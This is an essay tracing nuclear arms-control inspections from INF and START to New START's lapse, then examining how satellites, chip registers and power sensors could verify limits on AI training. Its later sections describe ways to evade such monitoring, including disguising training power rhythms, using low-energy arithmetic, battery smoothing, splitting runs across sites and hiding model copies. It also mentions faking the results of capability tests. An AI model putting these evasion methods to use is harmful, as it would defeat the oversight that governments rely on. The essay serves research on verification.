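The equipment was fairly simple. The US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal* lists infrared beams to measure passing vehicles, video cameras, weight sensors and, for Soviet monitors, cables along the fence that would signal a breach. The two sides had to agree on each camera's fixed field of view, so that monitors could not point it elsewhere. Soviet monitors at an American plant would send their video snapshots home unencrypted, so their hosts could see them.

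At bases too, inspectors could open only objects that were "large enough", meaning that every dimension was at least 97 per cent of that of the item they were looking for. If a missile stage were 10 metres long, for instance, they could look into a crate 9.7 metres long, provided that it was also wide and high enough, but not one 9.6 metres long. For Soviet missiles that existed in 1991, negotiators based these sizes on the SS-25.

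### Suspect sites that were already on a list

START allowed suspect-site inspections only at facilities the two sides had specified and at two kinds of plant added later: those that began making missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM, and those where permanent monitoring had ended. Inspectors could not use them to visit undeclared places, and could inspect the same facility this way no more than twice a year.

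This was much less access than Nitze had said START would need, but it suited the agencies that had objected in 1987 to Soviet visits near their secrets. The visits could show whether a known plant had secretly started to build mobile missiles. If a satellite photographed a suspicious shed somewhere else, inspectors had no right under the protocol to enter it on short notice. The Americans would have had to raise the photograph with the Russians and keep watching.

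### Covers, garages and unpaid bills

START took effect in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all took part in the inspections. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that American teams would visit 65 locations in the four countries during the baseline period, and that their teams would visit 38 in the United States. After that, each side's quota was 25 data update and warhead inspections a year, plus visits for purposes such as watching missiles being destroyed.

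Many disputes were small. Russian inspectors noticed that a Poseidon submarine missile at a museum in the Washington Navy Yard was not on the American list. It was an inert mock-up that had been there since 1980, and the Americans had forgotten to declare it. The first stages of the Minuteman II and III looked identical, so the Americans put permanent labels on them to help the Russians count. The Russians also asked about a launcher at the Vandenberg test range in California, outside the area open to inspectors. The Americans redrew the site diagram to let inspectors in, so the Russians no longer had to rely on satellites alone.

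The covers on warheads caused more lasting trouble. By 1997 Russian inspectors had raised concerns about how the Americans presented the front section of the Minuteman III. The Americans insisted that they were obeying the treaty, but began lifting parts of a safety screen so that inspectors could see the whole length of the front section. At one team's request, they also loosened the cords on the soft covers so that the cloth draped over the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could then see the vehicles' rough size and shape, and that the covers were not hanging over empty space.

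The Russians objected that year to the way the Americans had presented a Peacekeeper missile. The Americans gave them a photograph and promised to use the same arrangement in future. The Trident II, a submarine missile, raised similar questions. A document posted by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, describes a measuring device that the Americans demonstrated in February 2005. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the crew had fitted the cover the same way as at the demonstration.

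These disputes arose from the attempt to protect secrets. A larger or stiffer cover hides more of a warhead's design, but it also makes it easier to suspect that a second warhead is underneath. The Americans settled, or tried to settle, each dispute by revealing slightly more than they had planned.

A dispute over missile garages shows how closely inspections and satellite monitoring had to be coordinated. Russia had run short of money to finish garages for 18 SS-25s, nine at Drovyanaya and nine at Yoshkar-Ola, and was keeping the missiles in the bases' maintenance buildings. It could have cheated by showing inspectors nine missiles in the maintenance building while keeping nine others in the unfinished restricted area, or the reverse. In August 2000 the Americans accepted the arrangement temporarily, on the condition that any warhead inspection, or any request to display missiles for satellites,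 would cover both the building and the restricted area at the same time.

The parties also argued about transport and money. The Americans complained that Russia was carrying inspectors in An-12 aircraft with no equipment for passengers, and Russia promised to stop. In 1996 the parties agreed to stop billing each other for telemetry tapes, because the treaty set the price at zero. In 1998 they settled a claim of $57,205.20 for the cost of early exhibitions. The sums mattered little to either government, but arranging visits, sending notifications and interrupting military operations were a burden, and by the late 2000s both wanted a simpler system.

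### What New START kept and what it dropped

New START took effect in February 2011. Like its predecessor, it protected satellites from interference and required data exchanges, notifications and short-notice inspections at declared sites. It allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the base's figures and the warheads loaded on a missile. The other eight were "Type Two" visits to sites that had only non-deployed weapons.

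The main improvement was in counting warheads. Each side now had to state how many warheads were on each individual missile, and inspectors checked that number. Suppose that a missile could carry three warheads and its owner had declared one:

| Reentry vehicles found | Under START | Under New START |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Matches the declaration |
| 2 | Acceptable | False declaration |
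| 3 | Acceptable | False declaration |
| 4 | Over the limit for the type | False declaration |

One visit could therefore check whether the declared data were accurate, as well as whether a maximum had been exceeded. If several random checks matched the data, the Americans had more reason to trust the numbers for missiles they had not seen. Bombers were an exception. As the Arms Control Association notes, New START counted each nuclear-armed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The limit did not cover stored warheads.

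Other checks became weaker. The two sides exchanged only some of their telemetry, and neither kept a permanent post at the other's missile plants. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, argued that only two of START's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact, one of which was reliance on national technical means.

The Congressional Research Service gave a reason for accepting the simpler system. When START was negotiated, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviets had built and feared that some were hidden. By 2010 it had counted and monitored them for 15 years, and any missile hidden before the treaty would have been ageing, probably without proper maintenance. This argument is good for old missiles but weaker for new ones, because without monitors at the factory gate, the Americans had to learn about each new missile from Russian notifications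 and then look for it with satellites and at bases.

In the first 11 months, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each carried out all 18 of its inspections for 2011. By October of the second year, the Americans had carried out 14 inspections and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

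## How inspection lapsed, and what satellites were left to do

The INF Treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years and ran out at midnight on 31 May 2001. The ban on the missiles stayed in force, and an American official explained in the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* that governments could still check compliance with satellites and other national technical means.

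The inspections ended on friendly terms. Officials from the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics met in Moscow that May and signed a declaration that future negotiators would use the experience. An American statement posted by International Information Programs, a US government information service, counted 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties. The total, 851, is the number the State Department's fact sheet gave for American inspections alone, but 540 fits the inspection agency's 1994 table much better.

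The Russian inspectors went home from Utah. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, as the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* reported. START expired in 2009, and its successor did not provide for monitoring posts at factories.

### The dispute over the 9M729

Daniel Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, set out the main accusation in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. It concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile designed by the Russian bureau Novator. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either kind of test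 could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a vehicle and fly further than the treaty allowed.

Coats did not explain how the United States had observed the tests. It had given Russia their coordinates, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. This information must have come from satellites, radars, intercepted signals or spies, because American inspectors no longer had the right to visit.

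The Russians denied wrongdoing and asked for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to learn how the Americans had found out. The dispute over coded telemetry had stalled for the same reason. In late 2017 Washington published the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Moscow then acknowledged that the missile existed but described it as an improved version of the Iskander-M, a permitted short-range missile. It said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. The Americans estimated its range at 2,500 kilometres. By January 2019 Western officials were reporting four battalions with nearly 100 of the missiles (Chin 2019, *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*).

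Russia had its own complaints, some of them older. In 1999 it objected to the target rockets in American missile-defence tests, including the Hera, which the Americans had built from the upper stages of an old ICBM. In 2001 it argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Later it claimed that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, defends much of the Russian position and points out that soon after the treaty ended, the United States fired a long-range cruise missile from a land-based launcher of this type. The test was legal by then, but it supported Russia's technical argument.

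In January 2019 the two governments met in Geneva for a last attempt to resolve their dispute. Press reports said that the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the permitted range, if the Americans showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that inspecting a missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

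Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press, and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. *US Ready to Pull Out of Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia* (2019) reported that a Russian general called the display proof of "increased transparency". No American or NATO officials came. Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August.

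### Would inspectors have settled it?

Thompson was right about a canister, but a closer inspection could have revealed more. A cruise missile's range depends largely on how much fuel it carries. With the same engine and speed, a missile that flies 2,500 kilometres needs about five times as much fuel as one that flies 480. Inspectors who picked a 9M729 at random from a deployed battalion and measured its fuel tank might well have learned which government was right. American inspectors had once chosen and measured an SS-20 in a similar way. But Russia would have had to let a rival examine a new weapon, and if the Americans were right, the inspection would have given them proof.

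The original INF inspections would have helped less, even if they had continued. They covered only listed sites, and Russia could have built and based the new missile elsewhere. Inspectors might have seen a launcher at the Kapustin Yar test range, but they would then have had to recognise the new missile, which closely resembled others Novator was developing legally.

American intelligence had in any case found the missile. It reportedly noticed suspicious activity by 2008, and the government raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia did not deploy the missile until late 2016, according to press reports. So the Americans detected what they considered a violation before it mattered much militarily. In early 2017 James Mattis, soon to be defence secretary, still thought that it would give Russia no "significant military advantage". This met the standard for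 effective verification that Paul Nitze had described to senators in 1988.

The two governments failed to agree on a response. The treaty's commission, the obvious place to discuss the evidence, did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Stefanovich blames the Americans, who in Moscow's view were unwilling to address Russian concerns. Two meetings, in 2016 and 2017, achieved nothing. When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he also complained that China was not a party to the treaty, which inspections in Russia could not have changed.

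But inspectors might have made the evidence easier to use. After the original inspections, both governments had the same signed reports and photographs. In the 9M729 dispute, the American evidence came from secret sources that Washington would not reveal, so Moscow could keep denying the accusation and other countries had to decide whom to believe.

### New START loses its inspectors

The COVID-19 pandemic halted New START's inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) dates the last visits to 2021, but by either date the treaty went without inspections for most of its final years. Russia and the United States nevertheless extended it in 2021 for five more years, the maximum it allowed.

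By late 2022 American officials were trying to revive the talks, but Russia had invaded Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in their podcast *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could carry out inspections during a conventional war. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the Americans wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while they "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". Soviet officials had made the same objection for decades, and it had more force now that the United States was arming Ukraine. Both sides stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, though they continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

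In January 2025 the State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda treat this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for years after the last inspection. That is reasonable for silos, submarines and bombers, which analysts can count in satellite images, but less convincing for warheads, which the images normally don't show.

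The lost visits would have been most useful for checking warhead numbers. Each side could have made nearly 60 visits to bases with deployed weapons between March 2020 and February 2026. Suppose inspectors had checked one missile at random on each visit. If 5 per cent of Russian missiles had carried more warheads than declared, the inspectors would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, but only a 45 per cent chance if 1 per cent had.

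Inspectors could not have prevented the treaty from expiring on 5 February 2026, because it allowed no further extension and the two governments had not negotiated a replacement.

### Since the expiry

In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Those months passed without a new treaty. In July a Russian diplomat complained that the Americans were ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, Russian state television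 reported (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The statement also included no steps towards limiting weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts.

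Russian officials gave different impressions of what would follow. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported that the next day a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well. Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported that on 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects discussed in Shenzhen. Neither the summit statement nor these remarks promised inspections.

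### Fewer new agreements with verification

New agreements with strong verification had become rare long before New START expired. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four categories by how much oversight they included. In the top category, an independent body could check what states declared. In the second, states only reported on themselves, and in the third, agreements provided only for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements were in the bottom category, which had none of these measures. The paper counts 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

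These numbers give a rough idea of the trend. They came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published summary does not list how the team classified each agreement. The summary's examples don't quite fit its definition. The team names SALT as part of the golden age of independent inspection, but SALT had no inspectors, and under INF and START the two rivals inspected each other. Counting new agreements also leaves out work done under older ones and gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as START.

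Wan and colleagues attribute the boom to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". The INF record contains clearer evidence of vulnerability than of trust, since Reagan was accusing Moscow of breaking treaties in the same year he signed the INF Treaty.

### Satellites with the host's help

Morić and Korda, of Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, propose a temporary substitute. Russia and the United States would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Instead of allowing visits, each would expose weapons when the other's satellites passed overhead. They call this "cooperative technical means". The agreement could be informal, which would avoid ratification and make it easier for China and others to join.

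| Weapon | What the host would do | What satellites could show | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Open a door the other side had chosen | Whether the silo looks loaded | Whether the object inside is a dummy |
| Submarine missile | Open the hatches in port | The number of tubes, perhaps which are loaded | Whether a tube holds a missile or just a water seal |
| Mobile launcher | Mark it and leave it in the open at its base | The number at the base | The number away on patrol |
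| Bomber | Paint a code on it | Its type and location | The weapons stored nearby |
| Warheads on a missile | Remove the nose cover | The number of reentry vehicles | Which of them are nuclear |

The two sides could avoid the last check with a counting rule, as in SALT II and START.

Satellites pass over sites far more often than they did during SALT, when two photographs of an area every six months seemed demanding. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, and Morić and Korda argue that even commercial satellites now pass often enough to photograph the cranes and trucks at work. In 2021 private analysts using satellite pictures found hundreds of new silos in northern China.

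Many of the newer satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud. An analyst can compare the echoes from two passes to detect ground that a vehicle disturbed between them, even if the vehicle has gone. Software would do the first round of this work, for example by counting and classifying aircraft in radar images, then directing a sharper optical satellite to photograph the codes painted on them. For warhead stores, the proposal includes low-tech aids such as metal chains laid across the access roads. A passing lorry would shift the chains, and the radar would record the change.

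Morić and Korda expect a lower chance of detecting violations at first than with inspectors, and accept that a host might hide a few weapons or put an inflatable dummy in a silo. They also want inspectors to return when politics allows. Yet they write elsewhere that full cooperation could give the same transparency as New START, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainties in the table. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) were more cautious, writing that remote monitoring "may complement" on-site inspections.

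Morić and Korda hope that commercial images would let a government prove a violation in public without exposing its spy satellites. But they could not tell from a commercial picture with 30-centimetre resolution whether a submarine's open tubes held missiles. American government satellites can capture details of 10 centimetres or smaller, as the world learned in 2019 when Trump tweeted a secret photograph, but governments rarely publish such pictures. An argument over a loaded silo could therefore end up like the 9M729 dispute, with the best evidence kept secret.

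Automated analysis would produce false alarms. If software checked 50 storage sites once a day and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the images, it would raise about 180 false alarms a year. Analysts could dismiss many of them by looking at other pictures, but some would need an explanation from the host, and a host with secrets might refuse to give one. Morić and Korda consider such a refusal a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 is a strong argument against relying on that sign.

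The biggest doubt is whether Russia would agree. The proposal assumes that visits are the main obstacle, and Putin's complaint about access to nuclear facilities supports that assumption. A host would have more control over a satellite display than over a team of inspectors at its base. But Russia also stopped sending notifications, which require no foreigners on Russian soil, and under the proposal analysts would need those notifications to know where to look.

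## What satellites and inspectors could establish about a classified AI project

Data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, are the one part of an AI project that satellites can find and count much as they do missile silos. The rest is specialised chips, electricity, staff, code and model files. A model file holds the numbers that a training run produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats chips and data centres as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and adds that the research needs relatively few chips.

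| Part of the project | Satellite | Intercepted communications | Declaration | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Location, size and cooling equipment, if the site is large | Contracts and messages about the site | Location, owner and purpose | Whether the building matches its description |
| Chips | A rough number, worked out from the power supply | Purchases and shipments | Number, type and serial numbers | The number in the racks, and whether they match the list |
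| Power | The most the site could use | Possibly records from the electricity grid | Planned and actual use | Actual use, from a meter |
| Staff | Very little | Who works with whom, and perhaps on what | Names and roles | Answers in interviews |
| Code | Nothing | Fragments, if someone is careless | A description | Whatever the host agrees to show or run |
| Model files | Nothing | Large transfers, but seldom their contents | The models that exist and how the host trained them | Whether a declared file is genuine, but not whether copies exist elsewhere |

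Satellites are useful for the first three rows and almost useless for the others. Inspectors can help with every row, but only at places they know about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside the staff of laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That is plausible if the inspectors can question staff and read records. They would learn much less by walking between the racks, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

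### Finding the data centres

The largest data centres are easy to find. The biggest one tracked by the research group Epoch AI, at New Carlisle in Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers in November 2026, according to the group's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the buildings need cooling equipment on the roof or around the edges. TechSpot reported that Epoch's researchers use satellite pictures to identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans, then estimate the power from the count.

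Epoch also uses news reports, building permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. A classified project might provide none of these, and its builders could put misleading equipment on the roof. Epoch's results therefore show what outsiders can learn about companies that mostly don't hide. A government would have to use its own satellites and spies to get the missing information about a classified project.

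Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. They cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

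These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even facilities with chips equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They also looked at chip sales. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest. That would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, 20 times as many as the site in the next example would hold.

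### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a satellite photographs a site whose cooling equipment suggests 100 megawatts of power for computers. Suppose also that each accelerator, as engineers call a specialised AI chip, uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network around it. The site could then hold about 50,000 accelerators. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, then in 90 days the site could do

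50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The weakest assumption is the 2 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power and the computing power of 199,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100. At that ratio, and with each H100 doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the result for a 100-megawatt site would rise to 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

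The result is an upper limit. If the assumptions hold, the site could not have completed a larger training run in those 90 days, but it may have trained one model of that size, trained a hundred small ones, spent the whole time serving users, or stood idle. An infrared picture might show whether the building was giving off heat, but it would not distinguish training from serving users, since both produce heat. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place that may experiment on, train or deploy models, and it labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the Omaha site's user "speculative".

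How useful a ceiling is depends on the limit that governments want to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a certain number of operations. The example site would reach those limits after very different times:

| Proposed ban on training runs above | Number of proposals | Time the 100-megawatt site would need |
|---|---|---|
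| 10²⁴ operations | 1 | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 | 19 months |

A satellite could provide real reassurance if the limit were 10²⁷, because the site would have to work on one model for more than a year and a half to exceed it. The owner could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ overnight.

Negotiators could handle the uncertainty with a counting rule that treats every data centre as if it spent all its time training one model. SALT II used such a rule when it counted all 180 silos at two Soviet missile fields as holding MIRVed missiles. Overcounting silos only denied the Soviets some missiles they might have wanted, but overcounting data centres would restrict ordinary services, since the same buildings run AI for businesses and the public. Most governments would probably prefer to show how their chips had been used.

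### Chips in place of launchers

The best candidate for a countable unit is the chip. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, built an early comparison of nuclear and AI treaties around it in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He called his conclusion "qualified optimism" and argued that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. For example, governments would have to disclose where their data centres were, just as the superpowers had told each other where their missile bases were.

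Baker called for engineers to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and for governments to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. He pointed out that the superpowers had inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. He expected most of the checking to rely on mechanisms built into the chips, with inspectors making sure that nobody had tampered with them.

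He was optimistic partly because he found no known major failure in the record of the strongest nuclear inspection systems. But inspectors would not be able to reach hidden data centres, just as they could not reach the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe.

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out a fuller scheme that relied less on the chips themselves. It explained that chips are better to count than electricity, which has too many other uses, or code and data, which take up too little space. Chips also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Monitors could record serial numbers at the factories and look for them in data centres, much as START's inspectors followed mobile missiles from the factory gate.

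A launcher counted against the limit however it was used, but the same chip might train a banned model one day and serve customers the next. Inspectors would therefore need to account for what the chips are used for over time, as well as how many there are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, let others check it, and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

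In 90 days the example site would have 108 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 7 million of them, or 6.4 per cent. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account convincingly for about 94 per cent of the chips' time, and for more than 99 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations. Repairs and failed jobs alone might leave too much time unaccounted for to rule out the smaller run.

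Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking such accounts. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. They regard satellite pictures as a supplement. They think governments could use the methods that depend on people fairly soon, though nobody knows how well those would work against a small, loyal team. They judge that the technical methods can probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress.

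### Looking for an equivalent of the neutron count

An AI equivalent of the INF inspectors' neutron detector would distinguish training from other work without exposing the code or the model. The most promising candidate so far is measuring the chips' electricity use.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also disguised training in four ways, and an improved version of the software detected at least 99 per cent of it for three of the disguises.

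Chips also report their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training on several types of chip. Their accuracy was about 98 per cent in ordinary conditions, but detection fell to 43 per cent when the training was disguised in one of the ways they tested. A host could also falsify its own chips' readings more easily than those from another country's clamp on the cable.

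Both teams trained their software to recognize AI training, so a new disguise might fool it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on one H200 and set the software to flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 training sessions he had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

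Like the SS-25 benchmark for the neutron test, Kimpson's reference recording is useful only if it is genuine. When he added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the software missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms, so a verifier would have had no warning. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip was doing while they made the recording.

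Even with a good recording, an alarm would mean only that the chip was doing something its owner had not declared. Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, detectors on all 50,000 chips in the example would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is imprecise because it is based on a single false alarm, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before inspectors could investigate every alarm.

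A meter on the whole building would be simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to find that rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

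They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still caught 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

These results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other computing work can have a similar rhythm, and that a large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm out. The battery would be expensive, but a government running a secret project might well pay for it.

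Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could rule out. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends partly on the numbers it is multiplying, so a cheat could do the declared work with numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, even a perfect meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work might use a simpler kind of arithmetic, which the chip performs faster. In practice, the researchers hid 41 per cent.

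The 116 per cent figure falls to 5.9 per cent if we assume that the verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips, knows the monitored chip's clock speed, and can rule out the least demanding kinds of hidden work. No verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably. Nobody has tested whether the 5.9 per cent figure would hold across all 50,000 chips in the example, but if it did, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations could remain hidden over 90 days, more than twice one of the proposed limits.

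Other schemes would check the computing work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that copy the data travelling between computers, and a guarded facility that repeats some of the work and releases only an answer in an agreed form. Like the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the system would reveal as little else as possible. A related article, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets the standard that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, which is close to Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification. The system is still a design, and no government has installed one.

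Zero-knowledge proofs are another possible answer. They would let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its code or data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that, according to recent studies, these proofs are promising but impractical for the largest models. For now, they write, limits on training depend on what developers report about themselves. Researchers had only proposals when Baker published his report in 2023 and now also have measurements from real chips, but neither of the preparations he asked for is complete.

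### Can anyone measure what an AI system will do?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the comparison with missiles fails at a more basic level. In the case of the SS-20 and the SS-25, which they also cite, experts from either country could check a neutron reading against an objective standard. They say no comparable test can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers are studying what goes on inside these models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

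Satellites and inspectors could not establish how an AI system would behave. But Cold War inspectors used neutron detectors to count warheads, and the treaties never required them to predict when Moscow might launch a missile. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could also rely on physical quantities, such as chips, electricity and time.

Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on the number of operations in a training run may not capture the harm governments want to prevent. Both superpowers knew that a missile with three warheads could destroy more than a missile with one, whereas two training runs of equal size might produce a harmless translation program and a model that can break into computer networks. A rule about dangerous abilities would address the harm more directly, but inspectors would then have to test the model itself. A dishonest developer might recognise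 the test and fake the results, or give inspectors a different model.

### Scattered sites, copied files and cheaper training

A government could avoid detection by satellite by dividing its project among smaller sites. Twenty 5-megawatt sites would together have as much computing power as the 100-megawatt site, but each would be smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. The sites would have to exchange data while training one model, and other countries might notice the traffic. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers are finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

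Dividing the work among declared sites could hide it just as well. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need 6.4 per cent of the chips' time at one site like the example, but only 0.64 per cent at each of ten. If inspectors judged each site separately, they might dismiss every gap as a recording error, so they would have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

Copied files are a harder problem. A model made up of a trillion numbers stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and still have a hidden copy, whereas replacing a missile that INF inspectors had watched burn required a factory.

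*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. This could help inspectors detect a model sent out over the network, but not one carried out on a drive. Someone with a copy outside could run it for a few users on a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors would detect use on that scale, or that interviews would uncover it, since so few people would need to know. They suggest that developers might encrypt the model file so that only monitored chips could read it, but that would have to happen before anyone made an unprotected copy.

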